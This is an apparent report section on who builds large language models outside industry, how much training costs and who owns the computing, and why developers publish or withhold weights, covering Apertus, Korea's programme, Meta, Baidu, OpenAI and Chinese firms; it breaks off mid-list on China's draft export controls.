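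Among these case studies, Apertus is the clearest example of a public project that has continued after its first model. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can handle images and sound, and the team plans version 2.0 for 2027. In September, the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. According to Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, this gave the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use. They had gone a year without such feedback, which a company with its own chatbot would normally have. The project also uses a large share of Switzerland's public computing capacity, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, concedes that not everyone agrees with this.

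### South Korea's national programme

South Korea is also spending public money on national models, but it has given the work to consortia led by companies. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, the government launched the project in June 2025 and wanted models with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best. Hugging Face's spring report lists the original five lead companies as LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage.

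The programme is a knockout competition. By August 2026, Naver Cloud and NC AI had been eliminated, and the start-up Motif Technologies had joined. The ministry then eliminated Motif too, although its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Lee reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026) that Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores.

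This could happen because benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' opinions for 35 and users' ratings for 25, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, a Korean report on the ministry's briefing (안, 2026). The Artificial Analysis index made up 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If the ministry converted the index proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only four points. The gap between the best and worst teams on users' ratings alone was five points. The ministry said Motif had world-class technology but did slightly worse on usability.

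The three remaining teams can each use government-funded chips that would cost about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) to rent for six months. Two teams are due to reach the final in February 2027. A separate frontier project should start a month later, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

That project is much larger. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), including 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia chips, and participating companies must match the investment, as Nam reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). The existing project would then focus on industry-specific models.

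A company that loses can still receive public money. A consortium led by Naver Cloud has since won a government contract for a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

The Technology Innovation Institute, a public research institute in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. It published the model's weights but only part of the training data.

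### How large the models are

A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model* gives 15 trillion training tokens for Apertus, so training the larger, 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, the formula counts only those parameters. The next table applies the formula to five models from outside industry, each paired with a company model from about the same time. Falcon represents the state-backed programmes because South Korea's builders are companies.

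| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Company model | Compute compared with the company model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | Google's PaLM, April 2022 | 15% |
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Meta's LLaMA 2 70B, July 2023 | 450% |
| EleutherAI's Comma, June 2025 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 3% |
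| Apertus, September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 210% |
| Ai2's Olmo 3, November 2025 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 35% |

Apertus used about twice as much computing as Kimi K2, which was far better at programming, so a shortage of computing power can't fully explain why Apertus is behind. Its developers left out a lot of text that other companies use, and both AI Singapore and Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with Apertus, think this lowered its quality. Kimi K2's design also gets more out of each operation.

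The comparison depends heavily on which company model is used, however. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, also from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 80 times as much as Apertus.

There is no good comparison for late 2026 because the leading companies don't publish these figures. By the same formula, the largest Olmicro model took about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of what Olmo 3 took. Olmicro would probably have been small even without Ai2's funding troubles, because Ai2 designed it for researchers with modest equipment.

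### What the cases have in common

Most of these builders depend on governments or donors for computing power. BigScience, Apertus and SpeakLeash used public supercomputers, and EleutherAI used donated chips. In South Korea, even large companies get chips from the state. Falcon is the main exception, because Abu Dhabi could pay Amazon for computing power. Public computing centres also benefit, because a big training run is a good test of a new machine.

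EleutherAI, Ai2 and the Apertus team publish far more of their data and code than most companies do. BigScience and Falcon's developers published less, and South Korea's programme has mainly produced open weights, so public or charitable money does not guarantee full openness. These cases also do not show that builders outside industry are generally more open than companies. Linåker and colleagues looked only at open projects, and the five cases here are well known largely because they published so much.

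The evidence on staff and funding is mixed. EleutherAI's founders moved on, Ai2 lost its chief executive and the head of OLMo, and Masakhane hired a community manager because its volunteers kept leaving. But companies also lose people, including the six GPT-3 co-authors who helped found Anthropic. Without comparable turnover figures, it is impossible to say whether non-profits find it harder to keep people. Apertus has so far avoided a visible crisis of this kind, and South Korea's uncertainty comes mainly from the government's changes of plan.

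All five cases finished at least one model, and Linåker and colleagues acknowledge that their sample also favours successful projects. Neither group would include a university team that never got its computing time or ran out of money halfway through training. The cases therefore probably make building a language model outside a large company look easier than it is.

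## Training costs and access to computing power

Renting the chips to pretrain Ai2's Olmo 3, one of the larger recent models from a non-profit, would cost about $1.5 million, compared with about $490 million for xAI's Grok 4. A well-funded university could perhaps afford to pretrain Olmo 3, but not Grok 4. Cost therefore explains most of the companies' dominance among the very largest models, but much less of their lead among mid-sized ones.

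### From parameters to dollars

The rule of thumb used earlier to compare Apertus with Kimi K2, 6 × parameters × training tokens, suits dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For each token, the model performs two operations per weight: it multiplies a number by the weight and adds the result to a total. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. The formula ignores some smaller calculations.

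For Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, the formula gives about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Converting this into money takes a few assumptions:

- The chips are Nvidia H100s, which can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision.
- They achieve 40 per cent of that speed, the average that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assume for large training runs in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.
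- Renting one chip costs $2 an hour, roughly the general industry rate according to Epoch AI.
- The developer trains the model once, with no experiments or failed attempts.

One chip then performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The run needs about 733,000 chip-hours and costs $1.47 million. On 1,024 chips it would take a month. If the chips ran at 30 per cent of their top speed and cost $3 an hour, the bill would double to $2.9 million.

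In 2023, the US National Science Foundation capped its small research grants in computer science at $600,000 over three years. The full amount would buy about 40 per cent of the chip-hours for Olmo 3 and leave nothing to pay students. A research group with one machine with eight H100s would need more than ten years to train the model.

The same assumptions give a cost of roughly $690 million for Grok 4, whose training run is the largest with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI put the cost at $490 million. It estimated from xAI's public statements that the run took 246 million H100-hours, and multiplied this by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. A second calculation, based on electricity and the value the chips lost during the run, gave the same total. Epoch's figures imply that the chips ran at about 56 per cent of their 16-bit speed, which accounts for the difference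 from the $690 million figure. xAI's statements were often vague, so neither figure is precise.

### What a single run leaves out

Developers run many experiments before they train the model they release. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as the final training run. On that assumption, the computing for Olmo 3 would have cost between $1.8 million and $5.9 million.

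The largest companies may spend much more on experiments than on training a single model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and training, and $1.8 billion on running models for its users. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying these figures gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year.

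Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of research computing at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Both had to publish their accounts when they went public in January 2026. The next table uses Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 spending, in millions of dollars and as percentages of total spending.

| Company and period | Revenue | Total spending | Computing for research and training | Computing for users | Staff |
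|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year | 4,500 | 9,700 | 4,100 (42%) | 2,700 (28%) | at most 2,900 (30%) |
| MiniMax, January to September | 53 | 314 | 142 (45%) | 38 (12%) | 48 (15%) |
| Z.ai, January to June | 27 | 312 | 183 (59%) | 9 (3%) | 72 (23%) |

Anthropic's numbers are less certain, because they come from press reports of its projections, and its staff figure includes other costs.

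Staff accounted for a larger share of the cost of the four older models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Researchers and engineers made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs, including their equity. The team had to guess pay and working time, and assumed that a typical contributor earned $330,000 a year and spent a fifth of their time on the model.

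### How fast the cost has risen

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the final training run for 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. Their preferred method adds up the cost of electricity and the value the hardware loses during the run. They assume hardware keeps about 72 per cent of its value after a year. If a chip and its share of the servers and network cost $40,000, an hour of training on that chip would initially cost about $1.50, plus electricity.

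By this method, training GPT-4 cost $40 million and Gemini Ultra $30 million, and the cost of frontier training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average but showed almost the same growth rate. The gap can be much larger for individual models. Stanford HAI's estimate of $191 million for Gemini Ultra was based on rental prices, although Google trained the model on its own chips.

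Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chips, servers and network used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the training run. A company can spread that sum over many models and years of service to customers, but a university that wanted to train one large model would do better to rent the hardware.

More recent figures show faster growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023. These figures are fairly consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2.

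As a rough test of the two growth rates, Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million falls between the amounts they predict. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, growth of 2.4 times a year would give about $310 million by July 2025, when Grok 4 appeared, and growth of 3.5 times a year would give about $740 million.

No comparable public estimate exists for the leading models of late 2026, but companies' total spending has continued to rise. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Much of this spending pays for answering customers' requests, so the total is not a training cost.

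### Who owns the computers

In 2019, the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Pilz and colleagues collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers and added up their performance by type of owner. Companies' share of the total rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 to 15 per cent, and the rest had mixed ownership.

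The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and one large machine can noticeably change the totals. Governments publish more about their computers than companies do, so the missing machines probably belong mostly to companies, and the actual shift toward company ownership may be even larger than the recorded one.

Public capacity has also grown, by a factor of 1.8 a year according to Epoch AI, compared with 2.7 for private capacity. The largest known public machine in March 2025, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus. This comparison overstates the computing power available to academic researchers, because El Capitan is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

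Most leading model developers rent their computers. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A university can rent from the same cloud companies, but it can't afford as much because it lacks the revenue or investors that let OpenAI commit about $50 billion to computing for 2026.

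### Where the chips come from

By the end of 2025, the major chip designers had supplied computing capacity equal to about 17.1 million H100s, according to Stanford HAI. Nvidia's chips provided more than 60 per cent of it, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. The comparison is based on chips' top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, but real performance varies with the task. The total draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which bases many of its sales estimates on company accounts and analysts' reports. In most of its ranges, the high estimate is about twice the low one.

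OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, roughly a tenth of that total. The stock has since grown quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to another 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

Nvidia, AMD and Google design chips but do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, so an earthquake, a blockade or a production fault in Taiwan could delay nearly every developer. Dependence on TSMC probably helps the largest buyers when chips are scarce, because they can order years ahead and in huge quantities. It doesn't by itself explain why companies build more models than universities, since both use the same chips.

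### Earlier studies of the gap

Before ChatGPT appeared, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), all at Anthropic, compared the computing power behind major academic and industrial results. Their paper, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, reports a widening gap between universities and companies in the development of large models.

They also suggested that companies were willing to pay because scaling laws make the investment less risky. These laws describe regular relationships between how well a model predicts text and its size, data and computing power, so a developer can estimate what a larger model will achieve before buying the computing power. The same paper shows that particular skills are much harder to forecast. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the version with 175 billion got 80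 per cent right.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that all-academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing power, especially research on foundation models. They also found that academics were making more use of open models that companies had already trained.

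These studies all show that the two trends happened together, but they can't establish how many more large models universities would have built if computing had been cheaper.

### How much cost explains

Universities can afford to fine-tune models. By the same formula, fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about three chip-hours, which costs $6. A hundred attempts would cost $600. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that universities make up a quarter of language model developers, since their count includes many fine-tuned models.

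Hardly any university could spend $490 million on one training run. Differences in staff or data may decide which company leads, but cost alone is enough to explain why universities don't compete.

Training the larger version of Apertus, a model in the middle of the cost range, took an estimated 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $9 million, under the assumptions used for Olmo 3. A government, a rich foundation or a group of universities can pay that, as Switzerland did, but it is hard to explain why so few have.

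Owning a powerful enough computer is not sufficient either. By the same formula, training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Summit could perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, an estimate based on its 27,648 chips and Pilz and colleagues' comparison with Colossus. (A footnote in their paper gives ten times as much, apparently by mistake.) Even at a tenth of its top speed, Summit could have done the arithmetic for GPT-3 in under eleven days. The US government had enough computing power for such a model before OpenAI released one in 2020, but it used Summit for many kinds of science and had no team set up to build and sell a language model.

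Better methods can also make up for some of the missing computing power. Stanford HAI calls the results of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B comparable to Grok 4's on several tests and credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Grok 4 has almost 90 times as many parameters, and its pretraining took roughly 470 times as much computing as that of Olmo's base model. But on the one test that Stanford HAI charts, the 2025 edition of a high-school mathematics competition, Olmo scored 78.1 per cent and Grok 4 92.7 per cent, so Olmo got three times as many answers wrong. That is impressive for a model of its size, but "comparable" is generous. Data selection also cannot explain the whole result, because Think models receive extra training in step-by-step reasoning.

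Efficiency gains help everyone match the performance of earlier models. According to Epoch AI, the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier of about a year earlier. These gains mostly apply to running models rather than training them. If chips keep improving by 49 per cent a year and frontier training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, then in three years the Olmo 3 run would cost about $440,000, while the largest run would cost 43 times as much as it does now. A university could then build a useful model more easily, but would have more difficulty building a leading one.

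Smaller developers can also copy published ideas, but Epoch AI doubts that this could make up for having a tenth of the computing power. These developers still have to find out which ideas work and then spend months on a new training run.

Several other advantages help explain the companies' lead in the middle range:

- **Staff.** Few universities can offer engineers $330,000 a year, and academic careers reward papers more than years of work on one large system.
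- **Data.** Companies can buy material that others cannot easily get. Amazon, for example, signed a deal in 2025 to train on *New York Times* articles. Cottier and colleagues leave the purchase of data out of their estimates, so they understate this advantage.
- **Products.** A company with a popular chatbot learns from its users and can earn back the cost of training. The Apertus team worked for a year without feedback of that kind.

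Current revenue seems to matter less than having investors or a parent company willing to cover losses. In the periods shown in the table, MiniMax spent about six times its revenue and Z.ai nearly 12 times. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, yet Chinese companies build the strongest open-weight models. Investors accept such losses because they expect a share of later profits, which a university usually can't offer.

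### What public computing programmes offer

Governments can reduce the cost barrier by giving researchers computing time. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes between approaches based on general-purpose public supercomputers, public machines built for AI, decentralised provision and the market. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which the US National Science Foundation launched in 2024, combines some of these approaches by offering both time on government machines and computing donated by companies.

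The EU has the largest plans. It wants to build five "AI gigafactories", each with the computing power of at least 100,000 H100s, according to the think tank interface. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the capital cost, which implies a total of around €60 billion. Most of the rest would presumably have to come from private investors.

The table shows how long each machine would need for three final training runs if it did nothing else and ran at the efficiency assumed in the estimates above. It treats the chips in Britain's Isambard-AI as equal to H100s. In practice, developers would not spread a small run across 100,000 chips, because the chips would spend too much time exchanging data.

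| Machine | H100s or equivalent | Olmo 3 | Apertus 70B | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe, Stanford University | 248 | 4 months | 2 years | 113 years |
| Isambard-AI, a public machine in Bristol | 5,448 | 6 days | 5 weeks | 5 years |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 7 hours | 2 days | 3 to 4 months |
| Colossus 2, owned by SpaceX | 1,500,000 | half an hour | 3 hours | 1 week |

Existing public machines are large enough for models like Olmo 3 and Apertus, and a gigafactory could train a model on the scale of Grok 4. But Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and frontier training runs have been growing fivefold each year. The EU intends its gigafactories to run models as well as train them, so a developer may rarely get a whole machine for three months.

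## Why some developers publish weights and others do not

Companies tend to keep a model closed when it is well ahead of the open alternatives, and to publish its weights when they expect to gain more from wide use. Many publish a weaker model and sell access to a stronger one.

### What the statistics show

The best statistical evidence comes from Habibi, whose sample contains 86 language models with scores on the MMLU test of general knowledge. The study compares each model with the best open model available when it came out:

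y = α + β × (Q − Q*) + other factors

Here y is 1 if the developer published the weights and 0 otherwise, α is a constant, Q is the model's score out of 100, and Q* is the score of the best open model. The slope β is the change in the chance of release for each extra point of lead over the best open model.

Habibi estimates β at −0.010 to −0.011, so each additional 10 points of lead over the best open model goes with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that a model's weights are published. If the best open model scores 60, for example, a model that scores 80 is about 10 percentage points less likely to be open than one that scores 70. Once the regression accounts for the lead, a model's own score makes no measurable difference to that chance.

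The earlier figures on for-profit developers (14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish) and Big Tech (about 20 points more likely than other for-profit developers) come from the same regression, in which Big Tech means only Google, Meta and Microsoft. Because the two effects roughly cancel out, these three companies were about as likely to publish as universities and non-profits with an equal lead.

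The estimates are rough. The paper's standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 39 points for the Big Tech effect, which is based on only three companies, and of about 4 to 16 points for the effect of a 10-point lead. More seriously, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made most of the leading closed models, so a large lead may mainly indicate that one of these three built the model. The regression does not compare models from the same developer. The paper also dates from January 2025, before Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads.

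### The economics of giving a model away

Habibi explains the pattern with a mathematical model of one company that owns a language model and some of the products that could use it. In each period, the company either opens its model permanently or keeps it closed and charges for access. Quality then grows in one of two ways:

- open: next quality = current quality + ψ × the company's computing + φ × outsiders' computing
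- closed: next quality = current quality + ψ × the company's computing

ψ and φ measure how efficiently computing improves the model, and both are 0.5 in the paper's standard case. Suppose the company's model has a quality of 110 and an open rival has 100. The company uses 10 units of computing and outsiders use 30. If the company opens its model, its quality rises to 110 + 5 + 15 = 130. If the company keeps it closed, its quality rises only to 110 + 5 = 115. Outsiders who find the company's fees too high improve the open rival instead. If they use 20 of their 30 units on it, the rival reaches 110 and the company's lead shrinks from 10 to 5, but the company collects fees from its remaining customers.

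A company with a small lead cannot charge much for its model, so it does better by publishing the weights. Above a certain lead, the fees are worth more than outsiders' help. A company with few products gains little from a better model and also prefers the fees, while one that owns most of the possible products makes most of the improvements itself, so it needs less outside help. Companies between these two have the strongest reason to publish.

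Patent data suggest that even the largest technology companies cover only part of the technology for generating text. IBM has the most patent applications in this field, but they cover only 25 per cent of the technical categories that appear in such applications. Microsoft's cover 12 per cent. In 2023, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he planned to build generative AI into all of Meta's products and expected little revenue from Llama in the near term.

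Habibi also tested whether outsiders respond to an open release. After Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, about 6,400 language model researchers increased their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub by 40 to 140 per cent compared with about 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI. LLaMA may not have caused all of the increase, because interest in language models was already growing quickly and the researchers' activity had begun to rise before the release. The data also do not show how much of this work improved Meta's own models, which is the benefit the theory depends on.

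The theory leaves out safety, chip sales and government policy. It also limits the company to two choices, although a real company can publish one model and keep another closed, or charge only the largest users of an open model.

### Reasons to keep weights private

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that depends on selling access to its models. If it published Claude's weights under a permissive licence, any cloud company could sell the same model without paying Anthropic. But developers that publish weights can also sell access, as Moonshot does with its Kimi models. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that some open developers now require large companies to negotiate a separate licence, so that the developers can claim a share of the revenue when others resell access.

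OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 closed fits the idea that developers withhold weights to protect a lead, because GPT-3 was far better than the open models of 2020. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a counterexample. It is the strongest open-weight model, so Moonshot had a lead to protect by Habibi's measure, but it published the weights anyway. A leader also has more than weights to protect. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, points out that American laboratories guard their training methods and data as trade secrets.

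Developers also cite safety. A company can block a dangerous user of its API or withdraw a model, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. It is hard to tell how much this influences companies' decisions, because the safer choice is usually also the more profitable one. In Habibi's model, a company with a large lead even gains if regulation makes open development less efficient. The best evidence for a genuine safety motive is probably GPT-2, because OpenAI held back the full model for nine months in 2019 over concerns about misuse, when it had no API to sell.

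### Reasons to publish them

Economists have long observed that companies give software away to sell something that goes with it. For example, Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, promotes its open Qwen models as the basis for business software that customers can run on its cloud, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025). Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, which could bring Alibaba more cloud customers in South-East Asia. Google also has a cloud business, but it keeps Gemini closed and sells access to it there.

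A company that is behind its competitors can also use open release to win users. DeepSeek has no large cloud, but it has reportedly installed its models on the computers of Chinese public bodies, and at least 72 local government agencies had adopted versions of them by March 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt whether such strategies will make much money, since developers still have to sell something else to the users of a free model. Companies that are behind do not always publish their weights. Mistral trailed the leaders in 2025 but kept Mistral Medium 3 closed.

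New companies need users, investors and staff, and Luong argues that popular open models helped Moonshot and MiniMax attract all three. Luong notes that MiniMax's share price doubled on its first day of trading in January 2026, but investors may have had other reasons for buying the shares. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence says it has recruited staff through open releases, which is more direct evidence, though self-reported. Openness seems less useful for keeping staff, judging by the departures from Meta's LLaMA team and from Ai2.

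Scientific norms are the most convincing explanation for why Ai2 and EleutherAI publish weights. Both also publish training data and checkpoints, which are useful to researchers but which most commercial users do not need. The for-profit effect in Habibi's regression is consistent with this explanation, but universities and non-profits also have less to sell, and the regression cannot separate the two causes.

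### Meta: from Llama to Muse

Meta first allowed commercial use of its Llama models with LLaMA 2 in July 2023. By late 2025, press reports suggested that it might keep its next flagship model closed, and in 2026 it kept the first models of its new Muse family closed. It resumed publishing weights in August with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and runs on a home computer with one good graphics card. The model has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026).

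In October, Meta announced its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept them closed. A few days later it published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and is much larger than Glimmer. Meta describes it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The title *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) fairly describes this release, but not Meta's policy as a whole.

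Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. The preview image for Meta's announcement has "muse-spark-1-2" in its file name, which supports this. Meta had already moved on to version 1.3 by the time of the announcement. Version 1.1 came out only on 9 July, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, so the published model was probably no more than three months old.

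These choices fit the theory about leads well. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so Meta gave up no lead over open rivals by releasing it. Muse Wonder, by contrast, is close to the best closed models.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance when explaining the company's approach (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The extra safety training suggests that Meta takes the risk of misuse seriously, but the licence also has a clear commercial purpose. A company whose total revenue exceeds $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to use the model in its products. Products must also display the words "Built with Muse". Lambert expects many developers to ignore such terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

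### Baidu: from closed models to ERNIE 4.5 and 5.5

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, was one of China's best-known defenders of closed models. He repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). But in June 2025, Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the release to competitive pressure from permissively licensed models such as DeepSeek's.

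Baidu's change was only partial, because it then kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. On 6 November 2026 it published ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, a model for others to adapt. This model has 280 billion parameters, less than a seventh as many as ERNIE 5.0.

Baidu opened API access to a post-trained version five days later (TechNode, *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview*, 2026) and released that version's weights on 24 November (TechNode, *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context*, 2026). For 13 days, anyone who wanted the finished model had to use Baidu's service or post-train the base model themselves. Moonshot left a similar gap between the API and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A short delay like this lets a developer sell access before other companies can host the model, although Baidu may just have needed time to prepare the files.

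### OpenAI: gpt-oss

OpenAI did not publish the weights of any major language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025. It released gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, chief executive Sam Altman had said OpenAI was on the wrong side of history on open source. The timing suggests that DeepSeek influenced OpenAI as well as Baidu.

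OpenAI gave up little by publishing gpt-oss. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger closed model. Meinhardt and colleagues report that by 4 December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese developers ranked above gpt-oss-120b on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. gpt-oss-120b did better on the Artificial Analysis index, scoring 59 points, compared with 58 for the best DeepSeek model in the same table and 66 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI has kept its flagship models closed, including GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

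Meta, Baidu and OpenAI all publish some models and keep stronger or larger ones closed. Google likewise publishes Gemma but keeps Gemini closed. Because these cases compare models from the same developer, they support the link between having a lead and keeping a model closed in a way that Habibi's regression cannot. But they cover only a few prominent companies, and Moonshot publishes its best model.

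### Why Chinese companies chose open release

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's Llama, then trained and published their own models. The Stanford brief and the congressional commission's paper give similar accounts of much of what followed but differ on how important the government was.

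Luong emphasises state policy and the shortage of chips. The Chinese government has promoted open-source AI since its 2017 national plan, and it wants companies throughout the economy to use AI without depending on foreign technology. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. Luong leaves open whether China prefers open-source AI or has merely adapted to having fewer chips.

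A shortage of chips can make open release attractive, because other companies can then serve the users the developer has no capacity for. Bloomberg estimates that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China is $98 billion. Chinese customers are also less willing to pay for software, so developers there give up less revenue when they publish a model.

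Meinhardt and colleagues put more weight on the companies' own reasons, such as gaining credibility among researchers and attracting users to their paid services. They say the state helped mainly by training engineers, funding research and supporting the construction of computing centres. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. China's premier invited its founder to a high-level meeting only after DeepSeek-V3 had attracted wide attention.

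The number of open models has grown faster in China than in the United States, but American developers have added more of them. Luong uses Epoch AI's database to show that the Chinese total rose by 305 between 2022 and 2025, from 32 to 337, while the American total rose by 409, from 213 to 622. Chinese developers have had more open models than closed ones since 2023, whereas American developers have always had more closed ones. The Chinese government reports a much higher figure of 1,509 open releases, perhaps because it counts more derivatives.

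The timing favours the Stanford account. The government had supported open source for eight years before Baidu switched to open release, about five months after DeepSeek-R1 appeared. State policy made open release easier and politically safe, but competition better explains why so many companies adopted it in 2025.

This support may not last. Meinhardt and colleagues warned that a serious incident or a threat to national security could lead the government to restrict open models. In July 2026, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

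### What China's draft export controls exempt

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data. It would also restrict the core technology of any model that meets one of three thresholds, which 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, describes:

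- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- performance among the ten best models in the world

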